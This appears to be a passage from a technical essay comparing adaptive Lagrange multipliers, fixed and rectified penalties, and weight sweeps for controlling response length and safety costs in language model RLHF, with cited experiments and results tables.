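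Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple game. In its smallest version, one player changes x to increase the product xy, while the other changes y to reduce it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.1y to x and subtracts 0.1x from y. Starting from (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, −0.1) and then to (0.99, −0.2). It circles the solution, moving about 0.5% farther away with each step.

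In language model training, the KL term dampens such swings, but it may be too weak if its weight β is small and the steps are large. Li and colleagues tested a policy with two possible responses, using β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, and the ordinary updates never settled.

Even when the policy and multiplier keep moving, their averages over training may approach the solution. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a proof that, for smooth policies, the average overrun after K updates has a bound proportional to 1/K^(1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates.

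This guarantee is of limited use to a developer who wants to release the final model. If the policy swings between 1,500 and 2,500 tokens, its average over training can meet a 2,000-token budget while the final model exceeds it by 500. To get the average behaviour, the developer could save many versions of the policy and pick one at random for each prompt, but storing and running them all would be expensive. Averaging their parameters is cheaper and worked for Rame and colleagues' rewarded soups, but the proof doesn't apply to it.

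Stooke and colleagues reduce the swings by adding two terms to the multiplier update. One responds to the current overrun and the other to how fast the cost is rising. Li and colleagues instead use optimistic updates, which anticipate the next error. In their language model experiment, the multiplier update replaces the latest error g_t with

2g_t − g_(t−1)

If answers were 30% over the budget at the previous update and are 20% over now, the multiplier responds as if they were 10% over, because the overrun is shrinking.

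Li and colleagues proved that, if the policy can be any distribution, both the final policy and the average policy converge when the policy and the multiplier are updated optimistically. For a neural network, they proved only that the final policy comes within some distance of the solution, and that this distance depends on the errors in each update.

They also tested the method on a version of Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic version ended with higher reward and safer answers than the ordinary one, as scored by those same models. They had deliberately chosen step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable, so the advantage might disappear with smaller steps.

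### A fixed penalty on the excess

Another way to avoid oscillation is the fixed penalty on the excess that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses for harmful content. The equivalent for length, known as a rectified penalty, is

maximise F − c · max( E[L] − B, 0 )

At the ideal optimum, c only has to exceed the multiplier for the corresponding constraint. In the original example with a KL term, F rises by 0.6 per 100 tokens at a length of 264 tokens, and more slowly beyond that. With a budget of 264 tokens and any c above 0.6 per 100 tokens, the penalty for exceeding the budget is therefore larger than the gain in F. A penalty of 0.8 per 100 tokens on the whole length cuts the average to 206 tokens, but the same penalty on only the excess over the budget leaves it at 264.

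The developer doesn't know the multiplier in advance, but the theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives a sufficient weight. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy can gain at most 1 by breaking the limit, so the total penalty at the optimum can't exceed 1. A weight of 1/ε therefore limits the excess to ε. If the excess over a budget B is measured as a fraction of B, a weight of 20 limits the overrun to 5%.

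In theory, increasing the weight c further does no harm once the policy meets the limit. In practice, a weight of 30 moved all the responses into the region that the cost model classified as safe, but made many of them much less helpful. The developers chose their weight by trying several values, and acknowledge that the right one depends on the task.

They also separated the penalty's effect from that of their new cost model. Human evaluators judged whether the responses were safe, and whether they were both safe and helpful.

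| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Fixed penalty on the excess | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty on the excess | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty did better with both cost models, but its advantage was much smaller with the original one. The developers tuned the weight, so their method doesn't fully remove the need for a sweep.

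### Training runs and control over length

A constraint can save many training runs when the developer already knows the limit. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven runs, two to bracket the target and five to narrow the range, while a constrained method can reach the target in one run.

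Ramirez and colleagues also trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as penalty weights and as step sizes for updating a multiplier. None of the penalty weights came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised one that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a suitable weight. Neither experiment involved a language model. Updating the multiplier added about 5% to the training time in the classifier experiment and under 2% in the other.

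The saving can disappear if the developer has to find the limit first. Moskovitz and colleagues used as many runs to find their proxy points as to tune fixed weights. Trying several budgets, as Liu and colleagues did with LACONIC, is also a sweep. Sweeping budgets makes it easier to space out the lengths than sweeping weights, because evenly spaced weights can give very uneven lengths. In the modified example without a KL term, weights of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 all produce the 200-token response.

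Fixed weights that work well for one training run may be wrong for a longer one, as Moskovitz and colleagues found when they tripled the training time. A multiplier can adapt, but it needs enough time. In the classifier experiment, the five smallest step sizes failed because the multiplier grew too slowly to reach the right value before training ended.

A budget controls the average length on training prompts more directly than a sweep does, but not necessarily the length on other prompts. LACONIC's test answers, for example, were well over budget. In a sweep, the developer can measure each model's length on realistic requests before choosing one.

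Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make it easier to hold developers to a requirement. Raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can question, while lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning even if it allows more unsafe answers.

### What each method shows about over-optimisation

A single constrained run produces one point on the frontier and, if it converges, an estimate of the slope there. The multiplier shows roughly how much proxy reward the policy would gain from a slightly larger budget, but not whether the longer answers would be better. In the original example with a KL term, true quality peaks at about 270 tokens, but the multiplier there, about 0.58, does not indicate a peak. With a budget of 350 tokens, the policy would meet the limit exactly and still be over-optimised.

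A multiplier can reveal a different problem. If it never stops rising, the policy probably can't meet the limit, as Ramirez and colleagues note.

Finding a peak in quality requires models on both sides of it. Nohara and colleagues found peaks in accuracy at intermediate lengths because they trained models at many penalty strengths. The best strength varied between methods and models, so they call for methods that find the best length without a manual search. Moskovitz and colleagues try to avoid a manual search by looking for proxy points within a single run, but their method needs gold scores during training.

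A single constrained run cannot reliably show the length at which quality peaks, because the policy keeps learning as its answers get shorter. If quality improves as length falls from 4,000 tokens to 2,000, the extra training may be responsible. Separate runs of equal duration avoid this problem.

### Head-to-head evidence

The language model experiments give only limited evidence that a constraint leads to a better frontier. *LACONIC*, *LEASH* and *Safe RLHF* each tried at most seven fixed weights, so an untested weight might have matched the constrained model. *LACONIC*'s main comparison with a fixed penalty also used a different formula.

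In the ideal theory, a constraint can't improve the frontier, so any improvement must come from how training proceeds. For example, a penalty that starts light and increases later may let a policy learn to solve problems before it has to solve them briefly. A convincing test would be to train models at several budgets and several fixed weights, with the same cost formula and total computing time, and compare their gold scores at matched lengths on new prompts.

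Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to this for simulated robots. On each of eight tasks, they traced a frontier between reward and unsafe behaviour, using 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 and ten random seeds. They then compared the best fixed multiplier for each of two limits on unsafe behaviour with two adaptive methods, one using the ordinary update and the other using Stooke and colleagues' update without its term for how fast unsafe behaviour is increasing. The study took 2,480 training runs.

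Four of the tasks involved navigation, with cost limits of 10 and 25. The table shows how many of these tasks each method completed with an average cost within the limit.

| Multiplier | Within a limit of 10 | Within a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Ordinary update | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Stooke and colleagues' update | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The ordinary update slightly exceeded the looser limit, with average costs of 25.4 to 26.7. Stooke and colleagues' update exceeded the tighter limit by more on two tasks, with an average cost of 27.5 on one of them. At the looser limit, however, it earned the highest reward on three tasks among the methods that met the limit. Either update could therefore have looked better in a study that tested only one of these limits.

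Even trying 25 fixed multipliers did not always give precise control over cost. On one task with a cost limit of 25, the chosen multiplier led to an average cost of only 4.8. The reward was 45.2, compared with 46.1 for the best adaptive method, so using more of the limit would have added little reward.

Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently best and that the result depends heavily on the cost limit. Their experiments can't show how often language models would follow the same pattern, and they didn't test over-optimisation, because the reward was the actual objective rather than a proxy for human judgement.

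### Choosing a method

A sweep is the better choice when the developer doesn't yet know how length affects quality, for example with a new reward model. It also works when length is a preference and small differences don't matter. A constraint is more useful when the limit comes from outside training, such as a maximum computing cost, or when the developer has to meet the same limit with many models. Ramirez and colleagues similarly recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for firm requirements.

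The two methods also work in sequence. In simulated navigation and robot tasks, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sweeps eight fixed multipliers to set a ceiling for an adaptive one. The ceiling is the largest value tested before the average reward falls to 75% or less of its unpenalised level. Across five environments, the ceiling ranged from 1 to 30, and the adaptive multiplier's average peaked at 25–46% of the ceiling.

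A developer training a language model could sweep a few weights, score the resulting models with human ratings or another gold measure, and use the length of the best-scoring model as the budget for later runs. Training one model just below that budget and one just above it would help check whether the peak has moved. If the reward model or the mix of prompts changes substantially, the developer should repeat the sweep, because the old budget may allow over-optimisation or cut off useful reasoning.
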